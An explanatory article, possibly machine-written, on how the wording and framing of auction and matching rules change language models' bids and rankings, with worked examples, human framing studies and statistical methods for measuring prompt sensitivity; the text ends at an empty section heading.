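# How wording, framing and personas change the bids and reports of language models in auctions and other mechanisms

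## What should and should not change a bid

People and firms now give language models tasks with money at stake. A model might read the rules of an auction and return a bid, or read a list of schools and return a ranking, on behalf of whoever runs it. In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation and payments. A language model reads these rules as text, and the same rules can be described in many ways. Experimenters have found that a model's bid can change with the description even when the money at stake stays the same. Whether changing the bid is a mistake depends on what changed in the description and on the mechanism.

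### Two auctions and a matching procedure

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) introduces the field by dividing auctions according to their format and what the bidders know about the item. In the simplest case for information, each bidder has a private value, which means that they know what the item is worth to them and nothing the other bidders know would change it. A collector who wants a print to hang at home and will never resell it has something close to a private value. An oil company bidding for a drilling lease does not, because the oil is worth much the same to every company, and a company that saw a rival's geological tests would revise its estimate.

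First-price and second-price auctions matter most here. In both, each bidder submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Governments and companies commonly use first-price auctions to buy goods and award contracts, and search engines have used second-price auctions to sell advertising space.

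Suppose three people bid and one of them has a private value of 40. The table shows that bidder's profit for four possible bids against two sets of rival bids.

| Bid | Second-price, rivals bid 25 and 35 | Second-price, rivals bid 25 and 45 | First-price, rivals bid 25 and 35 | First-price, rivals bid 25 and 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
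| 50 | 5 | −5 | −10 | −10 |

In a second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 40 and faces rival bids of 25 and 35 can bid 40, win at a price of 35 and make a profit of 5. Bidding 50 would earn the same profit because the price would still be 35, and bidding 30 would lose the auction and earn nothing. If the rivals bid 25 and 45 instead, a bid of 40 loses the auction and costs nothing, while a bid of 50 wins at a price of 45 and loses 5. A bid of 36 does as well as 40 in both cases, but only by luck. If the highest rival bid had been 38, a bid of 40 would have earned 2 and a bid of 36 would have earned nothing.

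The argument holds for any numbers. If the bidder's value is v and the highest rival bid is h, the bidder pays h for winning, whatever their own bid was. The bidder therefore wants to win when h is below v and lose when h is above v, and a bid of exactly v always produces that result. Economists call a choice that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do, a dominant strategy. William Vickrey worked out this argument in 1961.

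The first-price auction has no dominant strategy, because the best bid depends on what the rivals bid. In the example, the best whole-number bid is 36 against rival bids of 25 and 35, but it would be 21 against bids of 10 and 20. A lower bid reduces both the price and the chance of winning, and the bidder can balance the two only by guessing what the others will do. Theory provides a benchmark for three bidders who care only about average profit and draw their values evenly from a range starting at zero. If each bids two thirds of their value, none can do better by changing. The bidder with a value of 40 would then bid about 27, which is good advice only if the other two also bid two thirds of their values.

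Deferred acceptance is a matching procedure for places that have no price, such as school seats. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1962, and as Roth recounts in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, it has since become the basis of clearinghouses for several labour markets and of school choice in Boston and New York City. Students submit rankings of schools. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, which compares them with the applicants it already holds and may reject some of those instead. This repeats until no school rejects anyone.

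Under deferred acceptance, students gain nothing by misreporting their rankings. Suppose Ana prefers North to South and South to East, and each school has one seat. North gives Ben priority over Ana, and South gives Ana priority over Caro. Ana and Ben apply to North while Caro applies to South. North rejects Ana, so she applies to South, which accepts her and drops Caro. Ana lost nothing by applying to North first, because South had not yet committed its seat. If acceptances were final in each round, as in Boston's earlier procedure, Caro would have kept the seat and Ana would have had reason to rank South first. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tests language models on both deferred acceptance and the second-price auction, since honest reporting is a dominant strategy in both.

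### The same choice under another description

Economists long took it for granted that wording should not matter. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) wrote that a rational choice depends on the set of available options "independently of how that set is described". He called this extensionality, a term he borrowed from logicians, and gave the example of a shopper whose income doubles on the same day as every price. The shopper can afford exactly the same baskets as before, and economists assume that the shopper buys the same one.

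The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this principle invariance. Their 1986 paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked the assumptions behind the standard theory of choice by how readily theorists accept them. Many theorists had challenged some of the other assumptions, but in their view everyone accepted invariance, usually without stating it. Their version gives a practical test. Two texts should lead a person to the same choice if that person would agree, on reflection, that both describe the same problem. This holds even when the person sees only one of the texts.

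People, including experts, fail this test. Arrow reports a study in which 84% of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for certain cancers when they read the chances of survival at each stage. The share was 50% among physicians who read the equivalent chances of death. The best-known example is in Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984). A disease threatens 600 people, and 72% of respondents chose a programme that would save 200 of them for certain over a gamble that would save 200 on average. When the certain option read "400 people will die", 22% of a second group chose it. Each of these descriptions is a frame, one of several ways to describe the same decision.

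In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two choices together, one about gains and one about losses. Of these people, 73% picked a pair of options that combined to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. A different pair they could have chosen gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A dominant option is easy to choose once someone has done the sums. Bidders in a sealed second-price auction must do the sums themselves, by building something like the table above, before it is obvious that 40 is the right bid.

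Kahneman and Tversky concluded that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible". They could think of only two remedies, one of which was to translate every version of a problem into the same standard form before choosing. A language model could in principle do this for an auction with a few lines of arithmetic, so their conclusion about people may not hold for models.

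### Four kinds of change to the text

Invariance applies only when two texts describe the same problem, and much of the difficulty in interpreting experiments on language models is deciding whether they do. A payoff-preserving change alters the text a participant reads but not the actions, outcomes, payments or information about values. We can sort the changes that experimenters and sellers make into four kinds.

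Pure redescription states the same rules or stakes in different words. For example, "the winner pays the second-highest bid" can become "if you win, you pay the highest of the other bids". Redescription also includes adding sentences that follow from the rules, such as a reminder that a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay if they do. A reader who had thought the rules through would learn nothing from that reminder. If a model bids better after reading it, the improvement is welcome, but it shows that the earlier bid depended on the wording.

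Other changes add facts that do not affect the payoff. For example, the auctioneer may mention the lot number, or the text may contain a figure that the bidder knows is random. If the bidder sees such a number before deciding, it may act as an anchor, pulling the bid towards itself. But the bidder's value is still 40 and the rules have not changed, so the bid should not change either. The experimenter has to make sure that the added fact is irrelevant to the bidder. The price a stranger paid for a similar print is irrelevant to a collector who knows what the print is worth to them, but informative to a dealer who plans to resell it.

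Instructions that may change the goal the model is given are harder to judge. They often take the form of a persona, which is a character, role or attitude that the prompt tells the model to adopt. An owner who writes "you must have this item" may value winning for its own sake. If winning is worth another 5 to the owner, the value is really 45, not the stated 40, and a bid of 45 is correct. If the owner meant the phrase only as emphasis and wants the profit computed on 40, the same bid is a mistake. The wording alone doesn't show which the owner meant, so an experimenter who calls the change payoff-preserving has to argue that the stated value and goal still apply.

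Messages may also carry information, especially when the sender knows something about the item. An inspection report on a used car ought to change bids, and the economist Paul Milgrom shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics partly for work on when sellers can expect more revenue from sharing expert appraisals with bidders. A seller's message may also be false, or true but selective. How much it should change a bid depends on what the bidder can infer from the seller's choice to send it.

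Only redescriptions and irrelevant facts can be assumed to leave payoffs unchanged. Informative messages and instructions about aims may give a sensible bidder good reason to change its bid, so counting every such change as a bias will overstate the problem.

### Why the second-price auction makes a clean test

Suppose a model bids 30 in a first-price auction under one description and 34 under an equivalent one. The two bids violate invariance, but it is hard to say which is wrong. Either could be the best reply to some belief about the rivals, and the best bid also depends on risk aversion, since a more cautious bidder bids more to improve its chance of winning.

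In a second-price auction with private values, neither beliefs about rivals nor attitude to risk should change a bid. A bidder who values the item at 40 does at least as well by bidding 40 as by bidding any other amount, whatever the rivals bid, so beliefs about them are irrelevant. Attitude to risk matters when a choice means accepting a worse result in some cases for a better one in others, but switching from another bid to 40 never makes the result worse. Anyone with that value who prefers more money to less should therefore bid 40. The experimenter knows the right answer in advance and can score each bid by its distance from the value. Deferred acceptance allows the same kind of scoring for rankings.

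Whether a change in the prompt should alter the bid can depend on the auction format. A rumour that there are ten other bidders is real information, and it should usually change the bid in a first-price auction, but not in a second-price auction with private values. Telling the model to be cautious changes the preferences it is meant to act on, but in the same second-price auction a cautious bidder with a value of 40 still has no reason to bid 35.

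The test assumes that bidders do not collude, that the model knows its value, and that its owner cares only about profit. A large error in the bid also does not always lose much money. In the table, a bid of 50 against rival bids of 25 and 35 earns the same 5 as the correct bid.

### People fail it too

An experiment with human bidders gives some idea of how much wording can change bids. Skillman and Vernarelli (2016), in *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, auctioned money itself, so the value of the item was clear. Economics students at the Rochester Institute of Technology each bid in four auctions, each for a total of $60. One auction offered a single $60 prize, and the others split the sum into a "monetary prize" and a "winner's bonus" of $55 and $5, $50 and $10, or $45 and $15. The highest bidder received $60 minus the bid, and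 tied winners were each paid in full. The students knew that they had at least 29 rivals. Theory predicts bids of almost $60 in those conditions.

The experimenters kept the 54 of 94 students who showed that they understood the rules. Their average bids fell with the prize, from $47.69 with the $5 bonus to $45.94 with the $10 bonus and $43.14 with the $15 bonus. Bids also bunched at the amount labeled "prize". When the prize was $45, 13 of the 54 bids were between $44 and $45, compared with 11 of the 162 bids in the other three auctions.

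The evidence that the prize works as an anchor is mixed. If it does, the undivided $60 should have drawn the highest bids, but its average of $45.43 was below two of the three split versions. Students could not bid above $60 in the undivided auction or the one with the $10 bonus, while the other two had no limit. Between the two auctions without a limit, bids averaged $4.55 higher with the $5 bonus than with the $15 bonus, as predicted. Between the two with a limit, bids averaged about 50 cents lower for the undivided prize than with the $10 bonus, contrary to the prediction. The bunching is stronger evidence because it appears at each of the three prize amounts. Of the excluded students, 34 misstated the highest bid allowed in the first pair of auctions, and 33 of them gave $50, the prize in one of the two. This suggests that some of a label's effect may come from readers who mistake it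 for a rule about bidding.

Since this was a first-price auction, no single bid of $45 was provably a mistake. Kayaba, Maekawa and Matsushima studied the second-price auction, where the right bid is known, in *The Effect of Framing in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2017 working paper, revised 2023). They paired students at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, in a laboratory and online, and gave one member of each pair a value of 9.5 points and the other 6.5. Half the students named a whole number from 0 to 15 as their bid. The rest accepted or refused a price of 1 point, then 2, and so on up to 15, without learning their rival's answers. The last price before a student's first refusal became their bid, and the second-price rule then determined who won and what they paid.

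| Result over 323 bids | One sealed number | Price by price |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 points above value | 52.1% | 17.7% |
| Within 2 points of value | 30.3% | 36.7% |
| At least 2 points below value | 17.6% | 45.6% |
| Average bid minus value | +2.20 | −1.58 |
| Average distance from value | 4.34 | 3.66 |

The price-by-price version replaced most of the overbidding with underbidding, and accuracy improved only a little. Some of the low bids were probably mistakes, since 37 of the 158 students in that group refused a price and then accepted a higher one. Without those students, the average bid was half a point below value and the average distance from value was 3.17. Kayaba and colleagues suggest that people who name a single number half-imagine that a high bid will induce the rival to bid lower, and that going through the prices in order dispels the idea. Their comparison cannot isolate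 the effect of wording, because the two groups read different instructions and also answered in different ways, with one group naming a single number and the other making fifteen decisions.

Human bidding errors do not carry over unchanged to language models. Zhu and colleagues ran sealed second-price auctions with values from 0 to 49. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B all bid below their values, by 0.5 to 5.3 on average, whereas people mostly bid above theirs. Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because the models still made enough mistakes to study. More capable models they tried already bid close to their values, so a change of wording could improve their bids only a little.

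## How the sensitivity is measured

To test whether wording changes a bid, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. Kayaba and colleagues could not quite do this with their students. It is easier with language models, because the same model can bid in the same auction thousands of times with only one sentence changed. But using models also creates problems that are rare in experiments with people, such as thousands of word-for-word identical answers.

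### Running the comparison

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates auctions in much the way the first four steps below describe. The fifth step makes the comparison between wordings fair.

1. Draw the bidders' values from a stated range, such as whole numbers from 0 to 49, with a fixed random seed. A seed is a number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable, so every version of the prompt can use the same values.
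2. Build the prompt in blocks (the bidder's identity, the rules, the value, the form of the answer) and change only one. Zhu and colleagues changed only the block that explains the rules.
3. Ask for each bid in a separate call to the model, and let a program read the number from a marked field in the reply.
4. Work out the winner, the price and the profits from the bids.
5. Compare each bid with the bid the same model made at the same value under the original text.

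The values must match because a difference in values can look like an effect of the text. For example, if a model always bids 10% below its value, and its values average 30 under one text and 20 under another, it underbids on average by 3 under the first text and by 2 under the second.

Rerunning the original prompt unchanged also helps. Model output is partly random, so some bids will differ anyway, and the effect of a new wording has to stand out from that variation. *ReJump* (2025), a paper on analysing how models reason, divides the standard deviation of a result across three wordings by its standard deviation across three random seeds. A ratio near 1 means that rewording changes the result about as much as chance does. The ratio is only a rough guide, because each standard deviation comes from three results.

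Researchers also need to count missing answers. In the rising-price auctions that Shah and colleagues ran, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so there were no bids to score. If one wording causes more failures than another, the remaining bids under each wording may come from different sets of values, which would make their averages incomparable.

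### Scoring bids and rankings

In a second-price auction with private values, the signed bid deviation is the bid minus the value, b − v. The absolute bid deviation is the size of that gap, |b − v|. The average signed deviation shows whether bids tend to be above or below value, and the average absolute deviation shows how far they are from it. The made-up bids below show how much the two averages can differ.

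| Value | Bid under wording A | Bid under wording B | Bid under wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 | 21 | 28 | 17 |
| 30 | 29 | 22 | 27 |
| 40 | 41 | 48 | 37 |
| **Average signed deviation** | **0** | **0** | **−3** |
| **Average absolute deviation** | **1** | **8** | **3** |

Judged only by signed averages, C is the worst wording and A and B are equal, although bids under B miss by eight times as much as bids under A. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids in Zhu and colleagues' baseline auctions averaged only 49 cents below value, but over a larger pool of baseline bids the average distance from value was $2.02. One rewording cut that distance to $1.11 without improving the signed average.

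Dollar gaps are hard to compare between auctions with different stakes or payment rules. Shah and colleagues therefore use the scaled mean absolute deviation:

scaled mean absolute deviation = 100 × (average of |b − b\*|) ÷ (average of b\*)

Here b\* is the best bid in theory. In a second-price auction, b\* is the value, so wording B in the table scores 100 × 8 ÷ 25, or 32%. In a first-price auction with n bidders and evenly drawn values, b\* is (n − 1)/n times the value, or two thirds of the value for three bidders. GPT-4o scored 8.7% in second-price auctions and 27.6% in first-price ones. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.2% and 0.1%. The first-price scores need more caution because the best bid in those auctions depends on the rivals.

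For deferred acceptance, the ranking error is the share of pairs of schools that a submitted ranking puts in the wrong order. Suppose a student prefers North, South, East and West in that order, but submits South, North, East, West. One of the six pairs is wrong, so the error is about 17%. Swapping East and West instead would give the same error, though a mistake at the top of the list is more likely to change which school the student is assigned.

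Ranking error works only for complete rankings. When Zhu and colleagues had models answer questions about one school at a time, some students got a place after a single choice, and the scoring program recorded zero error for them. All four models had a ranking error of zero, but a separate check of each answer found that Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions.

There is little for these measures to detect in more capable models. Under the ordinary second-price rules, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the models' values by an average of 3 cents. A new wording can still make such bids worse.

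### Counting the evidence

Zhu and colleagues collected 14,073 bids in sealed second-price auctions, each with a short written plan. About 40% of the plans were exact copies of another plan that the same model had written under the same prompt for the same value, and copies always came with the same bid. Removing the copies left 8,839 bids. The copies occurred because the models ran at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0.5 these models answered almost the same way every time they saw a given value.

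Duplicate bids make an average look more precise than it is. The standard error of an average, the usual measure of its uncertainty, shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. Each model made 150 bids in the baseline condition, but there are only 50 whole-number values from 0 to 49. If a model always gave the same bid for a given value and each value came up three times, the 150 bids would amount to only 50 independent observations. The calculated standard error would then be too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Zhu and colleagues found that their main results held up when they dropped the duplicates.

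Even bids that differ may not be independent. Zhu and colleagues ran each model once under each prompt, in one batch of auctions, and anything peculiar to a batch affects all of its bids. Similarly, the marks of thirty pupils in one class are not thirty separate tests of a new textbook, because the pupils share a teacher. Zhu and colleagues therefore clustered the bids, which means they treated each batch, rather than each bid, as the unit of evidence. They used a bootstrap, which re-creates the data many times with random changes to whole batches and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

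Some of the comparisons rest on only 8 to 12 batches. A stricter check treats each of the four models as one unit, and even the two rewordings that helped most did not pass it. This check has only four units, so even if wording had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight.

They also tested twenty prompts at once. Researchers commonly accept a result when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect, is below 5%. If none of the twenty prompts had any effect, one would still pass on average. The chance of at least one passing would be about 64% if the tests were independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among accepted results. To apply it, the researcher ranks the p-values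 from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank.

The two rewordings that helped most had p-values of 0.015 and 0.017, the fourth and fifth smallest of the twenty. Correcting for all twenty comparisons raises the larger one to 0.017 × 20 ÷ 5 = 0.068. The smaller one also becomes 0.068, because the method never gives a smaller p-value a higher corrected value than a larger one. Both rewordings therefore meet the 5% threshold before correction but not after. Zhu and colleagues report both the corrected and uncorrected figures, and count these two among their four main comparisons. Using the uncorrected figure is fair if a researcher picks the comparison before seeing the results.

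A small or noisy experiment will fail to detect many real effects, so a result that misses the threshold does not show that the wording had no effect. To support a claim of no effect, a researcher can use an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance the largest change that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Zhu and colleagues set limits of 50 cents and $1. One of their prompts changed the average absolute deviation from $3.24 to $3.07 (p = 0.81), and they could rule out a change of more than $1. That limit is loose, because $1 is almost a third of the original deviation. The average also hides that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B bid better with that prompt, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o bid worse.

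### One frame in a thousand wordings

Even with all these precautions, an experimenter can measure the wrong thing, because the result may depend on the specific wording of the frame and of the prompt around it. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this problem, because the wording stays the same.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), a working paper since revised with 2026 models, shows how serious this can be. The revised version tests four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the main example, the model must reply with one letter to choose between flight A, which takes five hours and costs $200, and flight B, which takes two hours and costs $350. Because the weights are open, Mohammadi could read the probability of each letter directly, so random sampling of the answers doesn't affect the results.

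Mohammadi then changed "costs $200" to "costs only $200", a common way to make a price look small. The probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, so its more likely answer changed from B to A. A researcher who stopped there could have reported a framing effect.

To check it, Mohammadi wrote ten small edits that leave the question's meaning alone. Four change words, such as "Option" for "Flight" or "is priced at" for "costs". Six change the formatting, such as adding a blank line or replacing a comma with a semicolon. Mohammadi did not replace "do you prefer" with "would you choose", because that might change the meaning. Each edit can be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the question. The table shows how adding "only" changed the probability of choosing the cheaper flight across these versions. The last two columns are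 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Zero is an even split, and +1 is about a 73% chance of A.

| Model | Lowered it | No measurable change | Raised it | Effect in the original wording | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 429 | 248 | 347 | +0.38 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 334 | 557 | 133 | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,021 | 0 | 3 | −3.44 | −3.02 |
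| Gemma 4 12B | 994 | 7 | 23 | −1.00 | −3.04 |

For Muse Glimmer, adding "only" had the intended effect in 347 versions and the opposite effect in 429, and the average effect was almost zero. "Only" would have made no measurable difference if the question had said "is priced at" instead of "costs", with no other edit. Adding four invisible characters after the question, without "only", also raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531.

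In the two Gemma models, by contrast, "only" pushed choices towards the more expensive flight in nearly every version, and in more than 1,000 of the 1,024 versions when the flights swapped places. So a frame can have a consistent effect even if it is the opposite of the intended one. Testing a single wording can also understate an effect. For Gemma 4 12B, the average effect across versions was three times the effect of the original wording.

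Mohammadi also measured how much each edit contributed when several were present. Because edits interact, this is difficult, and Mohammadi used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. An edit's Shapley value is the change it makes when added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the edits could be added. Suppose edit X alone raises the log-odds by 2, edit Y alone also raises them by 2, and the two together leave them unchanged. X raises the log-odds by 2 if added first and lowers them by 2 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.

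A Shapley value near zero can mean either that an edit does nothing or that it has large effects that cancel, so Mohammadi also reports each edit's effect when made alone and when made last. For example, putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it came last. The edit's Shapley value was −0.08.

Comparing the edits with a real change in price shows how large their effect is. Raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. Across sixteen questions about flights, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half the questions for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. For the Gemma models, the price change received more credit in three quarters of the questions.

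In a second version of the audit, Mohammadi replaced words with underscores and divided the credit for the answer among all 49 pieces of the prompt. The two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of Muse Glimmer's credit, and the largest single share went to the letter B in the instruction about how to answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) likewise found that the template around a question affected models' raw output scores more than the question. But the share credited to the prices and times depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen 3.8 27B, their typical share rose from 19.1% to 64.7% when Mohammadi counted all the other words as one piece.

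One objection is that much reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers as wrong because they used unexpected words. More flexible grading substantially reduced the differences between templates. This problem affects bids less because they are numbers. It probably does not explain Mohammadi's results, since every model put over 90% of the probability on the letters A and B on the median prompt. However, Gemma 4 12B gave them only 5% on one prompt.

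The choice of question matters more. The flights involve a trade-off with no right answer, and Muse Glimmer was close to undecided, so a small push could change its choice. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models chose it with a probability above 0.9. The models also had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. A second-price auction has a right answer, and the bids of a model that can reason through it may vary much less.

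### Sampling paraphrases

Other recent experiments differ on how much the wording around a frame matters. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing changed the gap between choices under gain and loss descriptions by up to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the average shift between the two frames across seven models was 0.363 on the paper's measure of risk, whether the prompts used fixed templates or looser, conversational wording. Both results may be right, because individual models can change while the average stays the same.

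*Silent Arbitration* (2026) compares the effect of framing with a "paraphrase floor", the amount by which ordinary paraphrasing shifts a model's answers. The experiment gave models two conflicting instructions of equal standing and presented the conflict in three ways. Changing the presentation moved between 24% and 34% of the distribution of answers, depending on the model, while paraphrasing moved between 2% and 8%. However, the paraphrases changed only the phrase that joined the two instructions, so bolder rewriting might have raised the floor.

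Many existing metrics measure instability regardless of direction. One is output consistency, the share of questions that a model answers identically under every template. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared it with a finer measure across 50 open models and found that the two largely agree. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews others, including a model's performance under the worst of several equivalent prompts, which is useful when someone else picks the words. But a framing effect is a shift in a particular direction, as *More or Less Wrong* (2025) points out. To measure one, an experimenter should write several paraphrases of the prompt, run each with and without the frame, and take the difference within each paraphrase.

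The number of paraphrases then matters more than the number of bids. Suppose the true effect of a frame varies between wordings with a standard deviation of s, and the differences between paired bids vary around it with a standard deviation of r. With W wordings and N pairs of bids in total, the standard error of the average effect is

√(s²/W + r²/N)

More bids reduce only the second term. If s is $2, r is $5 and there are 1,000 pairs in total, the standard error is about $2.01 with one wording, $0.65 with ten and $0.35 with forty. An experimenter who uses all 1,000 pairs on one wording therefore gets a very precise estimate of that wording's effect but learns little about the effect of the frame.

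Researchers should report the spread between wordings alongside the average because more data will not remove it. Suppose a frame reduces the average absolute deviation by $1, with a standard deviation of $2 between wordings. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 31% of wordings increase the deviation. A researcher studying the frame in general may care mostly about the average, but an owner who will use only one prompt needs to know about that 31%. The observed spread is somewhat too large because it includes noise from the bids. With 25 pairs per wording, that noise adds r²/25, or 1, to the true variance of 4, and the researcher should subtract it.

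The paraphrases must also differ enough to be worth sampling. Mohammadi's 1,024 versions all come from ten small edits to one question, so they are far from independent. Mohammadi recommends writing down the edits, and which of them should not change the answer, before running any prompt. Otherwise a researcher can keep trying wordings until one gives the result they want, which Mohammadi calls prompt hacking. Testing one edit takes only two prompts, while testing every combination of ten edits and a price change takes 2,048.

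Most experiments on auctions have not tested several wordings of the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues wrote one text for each of their twenty prompts. Two of the texts described a sealed bid in similar terms, as the price at which a bidder would leave a rising-price auction. The average absolute deviation fell from $3.20 to $2.24 with one and rose to $3.41 with the other, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

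## Rewording the rules

The most superficial way to reword an auction is to change the currency or translate the rules. A bidder with a private value of 40 should bid 40 in a second-price auction whether the prize is worth 40 dollars or 40 euros, and whether the rules are in English or Hindi. A bigger change is to rewrite the sentences about who wins and what the winner pays. Such rewrites have changed models' bids substantially even when they described the same auction, sometimes moving them towards the correct bid and sometimes away from it.

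### Currency and language

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Shah and colleagues ran first-price and second-price auctions among GPT-4 models with values and bids in euros, roubles, yen and rupees instead of dollars. They also translated the rules into Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Hindi. Bidding stayed largely the same, except in the first-price auction in Russian, where the models bid close to their values. Shah and colleagues concluded that naive changes of this kind hardly matter.

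A bidder who wins a first-price auction by bidding their full value earns nothing, and the benchmark bid with three bidders is two thirds of value. The Russian rules correctly stated that the winner pays their own bid, so a mistranslated payment rule does not explain the result.

The evidence for the general conclusion is thin. The main experiments in that version consisted of five runs of fifteen rounds each, with three bidders and values from 0 to 99. For the currency and language tests, Shah and colleagues only plotted the bids, and reported neither the number of runs nor a statistical test. Plots can look alike even when the bids differ by several per cent of value, and without a test readers can't tell how large a difference the experiment would have missed.

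The translated prompts also contain errors. In the appendix, the Chinese rules for first-price and second-price auctions appear under each other's headings. If Shah and colleagues swapped the texts only when preparing the appendix, the results are unaffected. If they ran the auctions that way, the models in the "first-price" auction read second-price rules, and a plot that looked normal for a first-price auction would suggest that the models hadn't followed those rules. The Russian and Chinese texts also combine a rouble or yen sign with the word "dollars".

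Changing the currency is a clean test only in the second-price auction. A prize of 99 yen is worth less than a dollar, and a prize of 99 euros is worth more than 100 times as much as the yen prize. In a first-price auction, a cautious bidder might reasonably shade less, meaning bid closer to value, when the stakes are high. Shah and colleagues dropped the claim about language and currency from the abstract of their September 2026 version but kept the prompts in its appendix.

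### Restating the payment rule and explaining it

Zhu and colleagues kept the currency and language the same and changed the explanation of the second-price rule for their four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B). The ordinary text was "The highest bidder wins the prize and pays the second-highest bid", and the next sentence explained how the winner's earnings depend on their value and the price. Three of the alternative texts deal directly with payment.

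The "payoff safety" text adds a short argument to the rules. Its central sentence is "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." This is the key step in Vickrey's proof that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

The "payoff tree" sets out two cases. In Path A the bidder's bid is the highest, so the bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In Path B it is not, so the bidder loses and pays nothing. The text ends with a "key insight" that the bid determines the path, "not the payment in Path A".

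The "menu restatement" replaces the usual wording of the payment rule with a "price to win" for each bidder, which is the highest bid placed by anyone else. A bidder who bids more than this price wins the item and pays that price. The economists Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas developed descriptions of this type to make honest bidding easier to understand, since they show that rivals' bids set the price and a bidder only chooses whether to buy at it.

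| Text | Average distance from value with the ordinary rules | With the new text | p-value | p-value corrected for twenty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff safety | $3.20 | $1.95 | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| Payoff tree | $3.20 | $1.29 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| Menu restatement | $3.20 | $3.55 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The payoff safety text cut the average absolute deviation by 39% and the payoff tree cut it by 60%. Both improved the bids of all four models, but neither effect remained statistically significant after correction for twenty tests. The menu restatement had no detectable effect. It also did little for people. Shah and colleagues report that in the experiment by Gonczarowski and his co-authors, human bids missed by an average of $0.51 under the traditional description and $0.55 under the menu description.

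All three texts follow from the ordinary rules, but they differ in how much of the reasoning they spell out. The menu restatement only redescribes the rule, so the bidder must still work out why the rule makes honest bidding safe. The payoff tree redescribes the outcomes and explains what follows from them. The payoff safety text is almost entirely explanation. It also begins by telling the bidder to think of the bid as a maximum price, which nearly states the answer, since the most a sensible buyer would pay for something is what it is worth to them.

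An earlier draft of *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) described prompts like the payoff tree as help with reasoning "without disclosing the dominant strategy". That is literally true, because the tree never tells the model to bid its value, but it does contain the hardest step of the argument. So the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit comes from seeing the two cases laid out and how much comes from reading the tree's last sentence.

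The payoff tree helped most with the models that had bid furthest below their value. Gemma 3 27B's average bid rose from $5.27 below its value to $2.34 below, GPT-4o's from $3.28 below to $0.86 below, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from $1.63 below to $0.53 below. The payoff tree also made Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids less scattered, but didn't improve their average.

It is unclear whether the models understood the explanation. Zhu and colleagues looked for evidence in the models' written plans. None of the 600 plans written after the payoff safety text repeated its point that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the bidder pays. The second-price rule was mentioned in 32.7% of plans with the payoff tree and 33.0% without it. A model may have used the argument without writing it down, since the prompt asked for no more than 50 words. It may also have reacted to a cue such as "maximum price"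 without following the logic. Giving models false advice could help distinguish these two possibilities, because a model that only follows cues would also follow a misleading one.

### Explaining why rejection is safe

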